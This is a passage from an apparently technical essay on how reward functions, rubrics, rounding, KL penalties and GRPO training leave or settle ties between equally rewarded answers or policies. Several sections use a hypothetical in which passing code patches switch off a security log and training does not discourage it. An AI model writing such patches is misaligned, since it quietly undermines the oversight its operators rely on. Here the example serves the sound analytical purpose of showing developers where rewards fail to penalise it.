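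Ties also depend on whether the developer uses the judge's most likely grade or samples one. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives answer B a 7 with probability 0.9 and an 8 with probability 0.1. If the developer uses the most likely grade, both answers get 7 and tie. If the developer samples, the relevant reward is the expected grade, which is 7.4 for A and 7.1 for B, so A is strictly better. The two sampled grades will still be equal 58% of the time, so a tie in a training log doesn't prove a tie in the reward function.

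### Rubrics and their idle items

A rubric with J equally weighted pass/fail items has only J + 1 possible totals, and a binary checker is the case J = 1. In practice, the answers receive even fewer distinct totals, because an item that they all pass or all fail adds the same amount to each total.

*RuACT* (2026) measures how often rubric items fail to distinguish between answers. While a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, 35.7% of item observations were saturated (every answer in the group met the item) and 25.2% were unreachable (none did). The other 39% or so distinguished between answers, which corresponds to about four items in a ten-item rubric. Four equally weighted items allow only five different totals, so any group of eight answers must contain a tie. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) also attributes groups with identical rubric scores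 to saturation rather than to faulty rubrics.

These rates describe the answers a model currently writes, but a theorem about optimal policies concerns the best answers any policy could write. An item that the model cannot meet now may therefore separate those best answers later. Saturation is more worrying because if many different answers already meet every item, they are all optimal and will remain so.

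Two answers with the same verdict on every item tie under any weights. Answers with different verdicts can also tie. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, for example, an answer that meets only the first two items gets the same total as one that meets only the third. Weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 prevent such ties because every combination of items has a different total. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) replaces the simple total with a score from a statistical model of the kind used in educational testing. In groups of eight answers, this reduced the share of tied pairs from 5.8% to 3.6% on medical questions, but only from 20.6% to 19.1% on science questions. Perhaps most of the tied science answers had identical verdicts.

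Adding a second criterion can break more ties. *ARBOR* (2026) describes search agents whose main reward measures how closely the final answer matches the correct one. When a rubric also scored the agents' search strategy, 32–42% of the groups that had tied on the main reward were no longer tied.

In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) designed a reward in which softer principles can't override hard rules, such as a word limit. An answer earns 1 point for each hard rule it satisfies. The judge also scores the softer principles from 0 to 100, and Liu and Wang add the average of these scores, divided by 101, to the total. This addition is always below 1, so an answer that satisfies more hard rules always gets a higher reward. Exact ties still occurred. Liu and Wang discarded 11,078 of 41,388 preference pairs, and 19.5% of the discarded pairs, or about 5% of all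 pairs, were ties.

Hard rules take priority only when finished answers are compared. A model that sometimes fails may still earn more reward on average if a lower chance of satisfying a hard rule comes with higher principle scores, as with Magistral's language bonus.

A tie-breaker can also switch itself off. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained a model to write reasoning that a second, fixed model then uses to solve a problem. The reward is

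0.5 × (result) + 0.5 × (quality of the reasoning) × (uplift),

where uplift is the increase in the second model's success rate when it has the reasoning. Two pieces of reasoning that both lead to a correct result can now earn different rewards. But if the second model always solves the problem without help and the reasoning does no harm, the uplift is 0, and good and bad reasoning both earn 0.5.

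### Rounding can create ties

A computer has to round a reward model's real-valued output. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores 7 binary digits after the leading 1, which gives 2⁷ = 128 values between each power of two and the next. Between 4 and 8, neighbouring values are 1/32 (about 0.031) apart.

Suppose 16 answers get scores in this range, each equally likely to land on any of the 128 values. The probability that all 16 differ is

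(127/128) × (126/128) × … × (113/128) ≈ 0.38,

so the group contains a tie about 62% of the time. The next table compares three formats and adds the probability that the tie is for the highest score.

| Format | Values from 4 up to 8 | Chance of any tie among 16 scores | Chance that the top score is tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 128 | 62% | 6% |
| float16 | 1,024 | 11% | 0.8% |
| float32 | 8,388,608 | 0.0014% | 0.0001% |

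A developer should check which format a particular system uses. For example, Skywork's sample code for its 27-billion-parameter reward model loads the model in bfloat16, so the head also computes its score in bfloat16 unless other code changes the format.

In this example, rounding creates ties only between answers that the reward model rates almost equally. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in scores. For d = 1/32, this probability is 50.8%.

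The RLHF Book notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. But this shift can change the number of ties, because bfloat16 is more precise near zero. It keeps 0.50 and 0.51 apart, for example, but rounds both 4.50 and 4.51 to 4.5.

Rounding creates more ties when a model squeezes its scores into the range from 0 to 1. In *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025) studied rerankers, which score documents by relevance to a search query. For one query, several documents scored exactly 1 in bfloat16. When Yang and colleagues computed only the last step in 32 bits, the top score was 0.9995 and the tenth was 0.9983.

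On one benchmark, the order of these tied documents could change a reranker's score by up to 25.6 points on a standard 100-point measure of ranking quality. Computing the last step in 32 bits reduced this maximum to 1.1 points. In some data sets the relevant documents came first in the file, so software that kept tied documents in file order overstated the reranker's quality.

For a reward model with a linear head, the equivalent fix is to run the head in 32 bits, since converting the score afterwards can't restore digits that rounding has removed. This doesn't undo rounding in earlier layers. Across a larger set of search tasks, the top 100 documents had an average of 81 different scores in bfloat16, 84 with the fix and almost 100 when the whole model ran in 32 bits.

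*Same Model, Different People* (2026) isolates the effect of the final rounding in two language models that predict people's income bracket from census data. Rounding the final scores to bfloat16 left 132 people exactly on the decision threshold for one model and 177 for the other. With float16, the numbers were 10 and 26.

### How often random scores leave a single best path

Many ordinary paths can tie with each other even when the best path is unique. Suppose an environment has n cells, each path visits a cell at most once, and each cell independently gets a random score from N equally likely levels. A path's value is the sum of its cells' scores. The isolation lemma, a result from theoretical computer science, states that exactly one set of cells has the highest total with probability at least 1 − n/N.

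The proof looks at one cell at a time:

1. Pick a cell c and fix the scores of all the other cells. Let A be the highest total of any path that avoids c, and let B be the highest total of any path through c, leaving out c's own score.
2. The best path through c ties with the best path that avoids it only if c's score is exactly A − B. At most one of the N levels equals this number, so the probability is at most 1/N.
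3. If two paths with different cells tie for best, at least one cell is on one path and not on the other. For that cell, the equation in step 2 must hold.
4. There are n cells, so the probability that the equation holds for any of them is at most n/N.

The bound depends on the number of cells and not on the number of paths, which can be vastly larger. Take a 20 by 20 grid in which the agent moves only right or down from one corner to the opposite one. It has about 35 billion paths. Every path includes the start and the goal, so only the other 398 cells matter. With 10,000 score levels from 0 to 9,999, the best path is unique with probability at least 1 − 398/10,000, or about 96%. Yet each path has 37 of these cells, so there are only 369,964 possible totals for 35 billion paths, and huge numbers of them must tie below the top. (Discounting doesn't affect the argument here, because every path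 that visits a given cell reaches it at the same step.)

The lemma doesn't help when rewards have few levels. In the 5 by 5 grid with the same two moves, 23 cells matter. The lower bound is 82% with 128 levels, but it is negative with a 9-point scale, so it rules nothing out.

Step 2 requires each cell's score to remain random after all the others are known, which real scores rarely do. Developers write rules that score many cells at once. If the score depends only on the distance to the goal, all the shortest routes tie, however many decimal places the score has. A learned model gives the same score to any two cells it can't distinguish, and a rubric gives the same score to any two answers that receive the same verdict on every criterion.

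Real scores also bunch together, but the proof still works if we replace 1/N with the probability of the most common level. If each cell has a 40% chance of getting the judge's most common grade, regardless of what the other cells get, the bound for even three cells is 1 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2. A 100-point scale doesn't help if one value is that common.

For a language model, each complete answer can be treated as a cell with its own score, so a path is a single answer. A bfloat16 score can take at most 65,536 values, far fewer than the number of possible answers, so some answers must tie, though not necessarily for the highest score.

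### Differences too small to mean anything

A reward with a unique optimum may still give no good reason to prefer it. Suppose a reward model scores two equally good answers 4.5003 and 4.5000. The scores are not tied, so a uniqueness theorem applies and only the first answer is optimal. But if the error in the scores is 0.02, this is a near tie, and the difference is not evidence that the first answer is better.

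Some of the error comes from the software. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* reports variation in reward-model scores and lists chat templates, truncation and possibly batch size among the causes. It describes a simple test of putting five copies of the same text in a batch and checking whether their scores match. Yang and colleagues note that, at low precision, batch size affects a model's internal numbers even for identical inputs.

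By scoring the same answers repeatedly, a developer can estimate how large a difference between two answers' scores must be before scoring error is an unlikely explanation. If repeated scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of s and the errors are independent, the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. With s = 0.02, error alone produces differences smaller than about 0.055 in 95% of comparisons.

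A perfectly repeatable score can also carry no information about quality. After Wang and colleagues moved GPT-4o to a 99-point scale, only 3% of pairs had tied rounded means. On those pairs, the unrounded mean favoured the better answer 53% of the time, barely above chance. Keeping the extra decimal places would have broken almost all of these ties without making the reward noticeably more accurate.

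Breaking ties with an irrelevant feature can do harm. Landesberg adjusted judges' scores for answer length, which broke many ties. Averaged over five judges, this recovered 2.6 percentage points more of the possible gain from picking the best answer, but the direction of the judges' preferences was wrong 3.7 points more often.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared using finer scores with discarding unreliable ones. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with two judges at a time. When the judges' grades for an answer differed by too much, they replaced its reward with the average for its group, so that it counted as neither good nor bad. With one pair of judges, this raised the model's score on a health benchmark from 0.307 to 0.347. With another pair, they replaced whole-number grades with expected grades, and the model scored 0.330,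 slightly below its score with the better judge alone. Combining the two methods gave the best score, 0.364.

When applying a theorem, it is safest for a developer to treat answers as tied if their rewards differ by less than the margin of error. A claim about the optimal policy is then reliable only if it holds for all the tied answers. Near ties can have large effects in training, because some methods rescale rewards within each group of answers, which magnifies tiny differences.

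### When answers should tie

Sometimes two responses should receive equal reward. If a user asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are both correct, and a reward model that scores one much higher than the other has learned something irrelevant.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts of this kind in a test for reward models. A model does well if every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one and the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose the correct colours score between 4.4 and 5.1, and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 4.0. The order is right, but the spread of 0.7 is larger than the gap of 0.4, so the model fails the second criterion. In training, it would reward a switch from the lowest-scoring correct colour to the highest-scoring one more than a switch from that wrong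 answer to the lowest-scoring correct colour.

The test requires only near ties, so a reward model can pass it while giving each of the seven colours a slightly different score. One colour is then still the unique optimum.

In 2025, the model with the highest average over all six parts of RewardBench 2 scored 81.2 on this part, while the best score among the leading models was 90.6. Training data made a large difference. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 7-billion-parameter language model on one or both of two preference datasets. The best models trained on a single dataset scored 62.4 and 56.0, and the best trained on both scored 87.6.

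A model can't learn that two answers are equally good from preference data in which every comparison has a winner, but developers can add ties as labels. *RubricRM* (2026) describes a reward model for images that compares two pictures on several dimensions, each of which can be a tie. In training, the model loses less reward for a mistake about a tie than for preferring the wrong picture. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes the complementary rule that rubric rewards should vary whenever answers differ in quality.

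Rounding scores to the size of their error makes many near ties exact, but it also exaggerates some differences. For example, rounding to the nearest 0.1 turns 4.549 into 4.5 and 4.551 into 4.6, so a gap of 0.002 becomes a gap of 0.1. A developer can avoid this by treating every answer within 0.1 of the top score as equally good.

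## What training does when the reward leaves a tie

A training run produces one model, even when the reward ranks many models equally, so something other than the reward settles the tie. For language models, this can be the base model that training starts from, a penalty for moving away from it, a limit on what the model can represent, or chance.

### A penalty for leaving the base model gives a single optimum

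Developers often use a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution q has moved from the base model's distribution a:

KL(q ‖ a) = Σ q(y) × log(q(y)/a(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With a penalty of strength β, training maximises

J(q) = expected reward − β × KL(q ‖ a).

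The best distribution multiplies each answer's base probability by the exponential of its reward over β:

p(y) = a(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange this formula into r(y) = β log(p(y)/a(y)) + β log Z and substitute it into J. The terms in a cancel, leaving

J(q) = β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ p).

The last term is zero only when q = p, so p is the only optimum. The argument works for every bounded reward, so the penalised objective has no exceptional set. If the reward is constant, p is the base model. But p gives every failing answer some probability, so it does not maximise the reward itself, and a theorem about reward-maximising policies does not cover it.

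With a binary reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, e^(1/β), so the ratios between them don't change. As β shrinks, the probability of failing answers approaches zero, leaving the base model restricted to passing answers. Dymetman illustrates this limit with five answers, three of which pass. The two middle rows below apply the formula to the same example.

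| Penalty strength β | First passing answer | Second passing answer | Third passing answer | Both failing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 |

The penalty preserves the base model's undesirable behaviors as well as its variety. If 2% of the base model's passing patches switch off a security log, then 2% of the optimal model's passing patches do too, for any β.

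### When the model cannot represent the optimum

A real model may be unable to represent p, in which case training produces a different distribution. Dymetman compares two alternatives in the five-answer example. The first passes 93% of the time and keeps the passing answers in nearly the right proportions. The second passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. Their KL divergences from the base model are 0.44 and 1.22. When the penalty is weak (β below about 0.064), the second scores higher despite its large loss of variety, because its 0.05 gain in pass rate exceeds its extra penalty of 0.78β.

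Dymetman also trained a model small enough for everything to be calculated exactly. It generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27. The base model generates a passing sequence about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses the last token based only on the middle one, without access to the first.

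The table shows the results of gradient ascent from the base model. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 for a single sequence and 3.3 for 27 equally likely ones. The base model's entropy is about 3.1. The target is the base model restricted to passing sequences, and its entropy is about 2.0.

| Penalty strength β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
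| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The model's limits explain only part of this collapse. To pass every time, the model has to follow each middle token with one fixed last token, so it can use at most three of the nine passing sequences. A mixture of 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions would also pass every time and would have a lower KL divergence than 000 alone, so it would score higher at every β, but gradient ascent didn't find it. Dymetman reports a similar failure in a model that can represent the target. With a weak penalty, gradient ascent still collapsed, but the collapse was much less severe when training started from the solution for a moderate penalty.

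How training divides answers between strategies depends on whether the model can recognise its own failures. Suppose the base model uses two strategies for a problem equally often, one of which works 96% of the time and the other 90%. If the model could recognise and avoid its failures, the optimum would divide passing answers between the strategies in the ratio 96 to 90. If it can choose a strategy but can't control whether the attempt succeeds, the strategies have expected rewards of 0.96 and 0.90. With β = 0.01, the optimal odds are then e⁶ to 1, or about 400 to 1, and the second strategy almost disappears.

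Reversing the two distributions in the KL divergence penalizes dropping any of the base model's options more harshly. In this example, it would leave the weaker strategy with about 8% of the probability instead of 0.25%. But *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the reversed penalty also lets one strategy take over once the reward gap is large enough relative to β.

### Without a penalty, the likelier answer pulls ahead

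Some developers leave out the KL penalty altogether. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what happens to tied answers in this case. They give each answer its own adjustable score, turn the scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function, and follow the gradient of expected reward. An answer's score then changes at a rate of

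(its probability) × (its reward − the average reward).

If two answers have the same reward, the second factor is the same for both, so the likelier answer's score rises faster. If they start equally likely, any imbalance in the random samples puts one ahead, and its lead then grows.

Suppose a model starts with a 30% chance of giving one passing answer, a 20% chance of giving another, and a 50% chance of giving a failing one. By the time the chance of failing has fallen to 1%, the first answer's share of passes has risen from 60% to about 83%. A weak KL penalty would have kept it at 60%. The drift slows as failures become rare, because the average reward approaches 1. A model can therefore become very reliable while still giving both answers.

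Sinha and colleagues tested a standard training method on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions. The trained model put most of its probability on one region, despite a bonus for randomness. When they divided each reward by the answer's share of the current sample, common answers lost their advantage and the model used all four regions. This fix makes tied answers equally likely instead of keeping the base model's proportions. With long texts, the developer also has to decide which texts count as the same answer, because two samples are almost never identical.

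### Evidence from larger models

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that when several solutions earn the same reward, reinforcement learning tends to favour those close to the base model. They used reinforcement learning, with a binary reward and no KL penalty, to train a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, science questions and tool use, and compared it with the same model trained to imitate example answers. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning kept the model closer to the base model and left its performance on older benchmarks nearly unchanged, while imitation noticeably reduced that performance.

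Shenfeld and colleagues then built a task with deliberate ties. A small network is given a handwritten digit and is correct if it outputs any digit of the same parity, so all five even digits are correct answers to a picture of a 4. Reinforcement learning again stayed closer to the starting network than training on an arbitrary choice among the correct labels. It came near the closest fully accurate labelling but did not reach it, and the network forgot even less when the researchers calculated that labelling and trained on it directly.

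This result is compatible with a loss of variety, because a model can stay close to its base in KL divergence and still use its second-best answer much less. In the example with two passing answers, the drift from 60% to 83% adds only about 0.12 to a divergence that would have been 0.64 without it.

Researchers often measure variety by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Dymetman cites several studies in which training with verifiable rewards raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large k, sometimes below the base model's level. But when Liu and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model with a reward for correct final answers, pass@128 on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, rose from 67% to 90%. A later stage, which rewarded the quality and brevity of correct reasoning, left pass@1 on one half of the 2025 competition at 53% but lowered pass@128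 from 93% to 80%. The drop is two problems out of 15, so it is weak evidence that breaking ties among correct answers reduces variety.

The training method also affects whether a model keeps equally rewarded answers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model is shown one correct answer and guides the model token by token. This guidance favours answers similar to the one shown, which is usually a common answer. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded regions, reinforcement learning kept both whenever it included a KL penalty, while self-distillation collapsed to one at every penalty strength.

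Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to find paths through graphs. The training graphs had short and long routes to a target, all equally correct. Both methods did well on new graphs of the same kind. When the researchers blocked the routes to one of the two targets, the self-distilled model failed completely because it had learned to rely on the easy routes.

### Groups of answers that give no update

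Many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, a checker or reward model scores them, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. If two answers out of eight pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. All the passing answers in a group get the same advantage, but a kind of passing answer that appears more often in the group receives more of the total reinforcement.

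If all the answers in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group is silent. (The formula would divide zero by zero, so developers set the advantages to zero or add a tiny number to the denominator.) When each answer passes independently with probability p, all G pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The silent-group rate is therefore

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

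| Chance that an answer passes | Silent groups, G = 8 | Silent groups, G = 16 | Silent groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

As a model learns to answer a prompt correctly every time, the reward stops changing its answers to that prompt. If all eight patches in a group pass and four of them switch off the security log, the group's rewards don't make the model any less likely to switch it off.

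An estimate of the silent-group rate based on the average pass rate across prompts can be far too low. If the model passes half the prompts 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, which would suggest a silent-group rate of 0.8% for groups of eight. The true rate is 92%. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that uneven difficulty always raises the rate. They logged 800 groups of four while training a 9-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, and 69% were silent, with 55% all wrong and 14.5% all right.

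Two studies found similar rates in answers collected outside training. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled 24,998 groups of eight answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 65–67% were silent, depending on the checker. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used a dataset of 215,608 maths problems, each with 64 answers from an 8-billion-parameter model. Groups of eight drawn from these answers were silent 43% of the time. On 11% of the problems, all 64 answers had the same result, so larger groups would hardly have helped on those problems.

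Xin points out that a silent group can still change the model if training includes a KL penalty. The penalty's gradient doesn't depend on the advantages, and it pulls the model back towards the base model's proportions. Without the penalty, the group contributes no gradient, but updates from other prompts still change the shared weights, so training on one task can settle a tie on another.

### Getting an update from silent groups

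Developers have several ways to avoid wasting silent groups:

- **Resampling.** DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards silent groups and samples more prompts until it has enough mixed ones. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 prompts, this improved the hardest prompts fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples.
- **A fixed baseline.** Nie and colleagues gave every correct answer an advantage of 1 and every wrong one −1, whatever the rest of the group did. With groups of four, accuracy after 200 steps averaged 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for the usual group-based advantages and 25.5% before training. With groups of eight, the usual method reached 81.7% and the fixed baseline 85.8%, so larger groups solved most of the problem by themselves.
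- **Hints.** Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second model to write hints for problems on which every answer was wrong. Average accuracy on maths benchmarks was 24.6% instead of 21.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model, and 44.2% instead of 41.1% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Each training step took 3.8 and 2.6 times as long.
- **Partial credit.** In their first stage, Liu and colleagues broke hard problems into sub-questions and rewarded each correct answer in order, up to the first mistake. Average accuracy ended about 10 percentage points higher than with a reward for final answers alone.

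These methods mostly help with groups in which every answer is wrong, where the model can still learn to pass. They don't train it to prefer one passing answer over another. Resampling discards groups in which every answer is correct, so any ties in them remain.

Training with a fixed baseline does use all-correct groups, but it can make the choice among tied answers more random. If the model always passes a prompt, every answer it writes gets an advantage of 1. The resulting updates average to zero over all possible samples, but each update makes the sampled answers more likely, so the model's preferences among tied answers can drift randomly.

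### How a near tie becomes a full-sized update

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards, so a difference of 0.001 can produce the same advantages as the difference between failure and success. Suppose a reward model scores the two answers in a group 0.700 and 0.701. The mean is 0.7005 and the standard deviation is 0.0005, so the advantages are −1 and 1. If the rewards are instead 0 for failure and 1 for success, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are again −1 and 1.

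The effect on a single answer can be greater in larger groups. If seven answers score 0.700 and the eighth scores 0.701, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as it would get if it were the only correct answer in the group.

This is harmful when the difference is smaller than the scoring error. Suppose the true qualities are 0.700 and 0.701, but each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The better answer then gets the higher score only about 51% of the time. If the error is new each time, most of the updates cancel out and mainly add noise. If the reward model makes the same error every time, perhaps because it scores bullet points slightly too high, the updates all push in the same direction and the model being trained steadily learns to write bullet points.

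Rounding can accidentally prevent this. In bfloat16, both 0.700 and 0.701 round to 0.6992, so the group's advantages are all zero. A developer can get a similar effect on purpose by adding a constant about the size of the scoring error to the denominator. With 0.02 added, the advantages for 0.700 and 0.701 shrink to about ±0.02, while those for 0 and 1 are still ±0.96.

Another option is to leave out the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. The advantages for scores of 0.700 and 0.701 are then only −0.0005 and 0.0005. But the division also gives extra weight to very hard prompts. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the quarter of prompts that started hardest reached an average pass rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Binary rewards have no such near ties, so the division is less risky with them than with a learned score.

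### When a checker makes the same mistake throughout a group

Xin found that a checker's mistakes on answers in the same group are often correlated, so comparing those answers does less to average out the mistakes than it would if they were independent. In the groups from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, checking errors had a correlation of 0.53, so eight answers gave about as much information about the checker's error rate as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers that differed only in their units, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Some of the correlation may arise because errors are more common on some problems than on others, an effect Xin's method doesn't separate out.

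A checker that makes the same mistake on every answer of one form can hide correct solutions or create a preference between them. Suppose it accepts "0.5" but wrongly rejects "1/2". If all eight answers in a group are "1/2", they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from eight correct solutions. If four answers are "1/2" and four are "0.5", a correct checker would reward all eight equally, but this one gives the "1/2" answers an advantage of −1 and the "0.5" answers an advantage of 1. Training then pushes the model towards decimals as strongly as if the fractions were wrong.

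How often this matters depends on the checker. Xin compared four rule-based checkers and found that any two of them gave an advantage different signs in at most 0.83% of groups. But these checkers can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

If a checker passes wrong answers as often as correct ones, the two tie in expected reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models what training does near this tie. In its model, training without a KL penalty eliminates wrong answers if the checker passes correct ones even slightly more often, and eliminates correct answers if it passes them slightly less often. Any positive penalty leaves a mixture of the two, although the mixture may be almost entirely wrong answers if the penalty is weak and the checker is bad.

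### Tracing how a run settled a tie

To investigate a particular tie, a developer can sample passing answers from the trained model and its base, and count how many from each have the feature in question, such as switching off the log. The developer can then repeat the training with different random seeds and count again.

If the share of passing patches that switch off the log stays close to the base model's in every training run, the base model probably settled the tie. If the share moves in the same direction every time, the developer should look for a common cause, such as a scoring error, a lead that grew during training, a habit learned on other prompts, or a limit on what the model can represent. If the share is 2% in the base model and 1%, 2% and 40% after three training runs, chance probably played a large part, and the developer can't predict the next run from any one of them.

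## Restating an "almost all" claim for the rewards a developer could have written

No developer would write most of the rewards that an "almost all" theorem covers. On the 5 by 5 grid, a reward can be any list of 25 numbers, but a developer usually chooses only where to put the goal and perhaps how much to penalize each step. The rewards a developer could have written form a reward family, and asking what is typical within that family is more useful than asking what is typical of all rewards.

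A claim that holds for almost all rewards can be false for every reward in the family. The rewards for which two policies tie form a hyperplane in the space of all rewards. If the family is flat, like a line or a plane, then either it lies within that hyperplane and the policies tie for every reward in the family, or the hyperplane takes up none of the family's volume. For example, all symmetric rewards for the T-shaped maze lie within the hyperplane where left and right have equal values, so a tie that has probability 0 among all rewards is certain within this family.

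### Rewards that are weighted sums of features

Suppose the developer fixes k features, each of which assigns a number to every state, and then chooses a weight for each one. The reward is

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

A policy's feature total is the expected discounted sum of a feature over time, and μ(π) is the list of policy π's k feature totals. If two policies have different feature totals, almost every weighting of the features gives them different expected discounted returns. Otherwise, they tie for every weighting.

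1. A policy's value is the inner product of its visit distribution with the reward vector. Substituting the weighted sum for the reward turns this into w·μ(π), the weights times the feature totals.
2. Two policies π and π′ therefore have equal values exactly when w·(μ(π) − μ(π′)) = 0.
3. If the totals agree, the bracket is zero and the equation holds for every w.
4. If they differ, the equation describes a hyperplane in the k-dimensional space of weights. As with rewards, the finitely many hyperplanes have no volume together, so almost every weighting separates all the pairs with different totals at once.

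The uniqueness theorem then becomes the claim that, for almost every weighting, all optimal policies have the same feature totals. They can still differ in anything the features leave out.

Requiring some weights to be negative makes no difference, because the allowed weights still fill a region with volume. Many developers fix the weight on success at 1 and tune only the others. Two policies with the same totals for the tunable features then tie at every setting of the weights if their success totals also match, and at no setting otherwise.

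A developer can use this result without listing every policy, by drawing one weighting at random from a continuous distribution and finding the optimal policies. With probability 1, any optimal policies that tie under this weighting tie under all weightings. The developer should repeat this with several draws, because different weightings can make different policies optimal.

### The muddy cell

On the 5 by 5 grid, let the feature "goal reached" be 1 for each step at the goal and "steps taken" be 1 for each step before that. With γ = 0.9, every shortest path has a discounted total of 4.30 for "goal reached" and 5.70 for "steps taken". All 70 shortest paths therefore tie, whatever the weights on the two features.

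A path that takes two extra steps has totals of 3.49 and 6.51. It ties with the shortest paths only if the two weights are equal, which gives every cell the same reward. Almost every weighting therefore distinguishes this path from the shortest ones, but two paths of the same length tie under every weighting.

Now suppose the cell in row 2, column 3 is muddy, and add a feature that is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Three routes lead from the start to this cell and ten lead from it to the goal, so 30 of the 70 shortest paths cross it. Those 30 all reach it after three steps, so each has a mud total of 0.9³ = 0.729, while the other 40 have a total of 0. Any negative weight on mud leaves only the other 40 tied for best.

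Suppose the cell in row 3, column 2 is muddy too. Another 30 shortest paths cross it, also after three steps, so no shortest path crosses both muddy cells. If the two cells share a single mud feature, all 60 muddy paths have the same totals and tie for every weighting. If each muddy cell has its own feature and weight, almost every weighting separates the two groups of 30. In both cases, the ten clean paths tie for best when the mud weights are negative.

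The same test applies to language models. Suppose a developer scores a language model's software patches with a weighted sum of tests passed, length and number of files changed. Two patches that match on all three features get the same score whatever the weights, even if only one of them switches off the security log. To score them differently, the developer has to add a feature that detects the change to the log.

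### Counting a finite family

A finite family has no volume, so the developer has to count cases instead. (An orbit, the family in Turner and colleagues' theorems, is finite when the environment is.)

Almost all rewards on this grid have a unique optimal visit distribution from every start, but no reward that puts a single goal in one of the 25 cells does. If the agent can start anywhere, each of these goals leaves 65,536 optimal policies, as the corner and centre goals did. If the agent starts in the top left corner, the nine goals in the first row or column, including the start itself, each have one shortest path, and the other 16, or 64%, have several.

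The developer can also count how often a particular conclusion holds. Suppose the agent starts in the top left corner, only the cell in row 2, column 3 is muddy, and the reward ignores mud.

| Does an optimal agent stay out of the mud? | Number of goals |
|---|---|
| Yes, on every shortest path | 13 |
| Only on some shortest paths | 11 |
| No, because the goal is the muddy cell | 1 |

"The agent stays out of the mud for most goals" therefore means at least 13 of the 25 goals if the developer knows nothing about how the agent breaks ties, and 24 if the agent always breaks them in favour of clean paths.

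These counts treat all goals as equally likely. If a developer puts the goal in the bottom right corner on 90% of tasks, that case should get 90% of the weight. It is one of the 11 cases that depend on tie-breaking.

### What a little noise changes

Adding a little random noise to a reward makes it generic in the sense that its optimum becomes unique, and a common reply is therefore that ties don't matter. Finding the best visit distribution is a linear program, which means maximising a linear function subject to linear constraints. Drusvyatskiy and Lewis (2010), in *Generic nondegeneracy in convex optimization*, describe it as well known that for almost every objective, a linear program with an optimal solution has only one.

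But the developer has to draw the noise once and keep it. If the software adds fresh noise with an average of zero each time it computes a reward, the expected rewards don't change and all the ties remain.

Noise that does break the ties also determines which of the tied policies wins. Here are two ways to add a tiny amount of it to the grid with one muddy cell, again with a reward that ignores mud:

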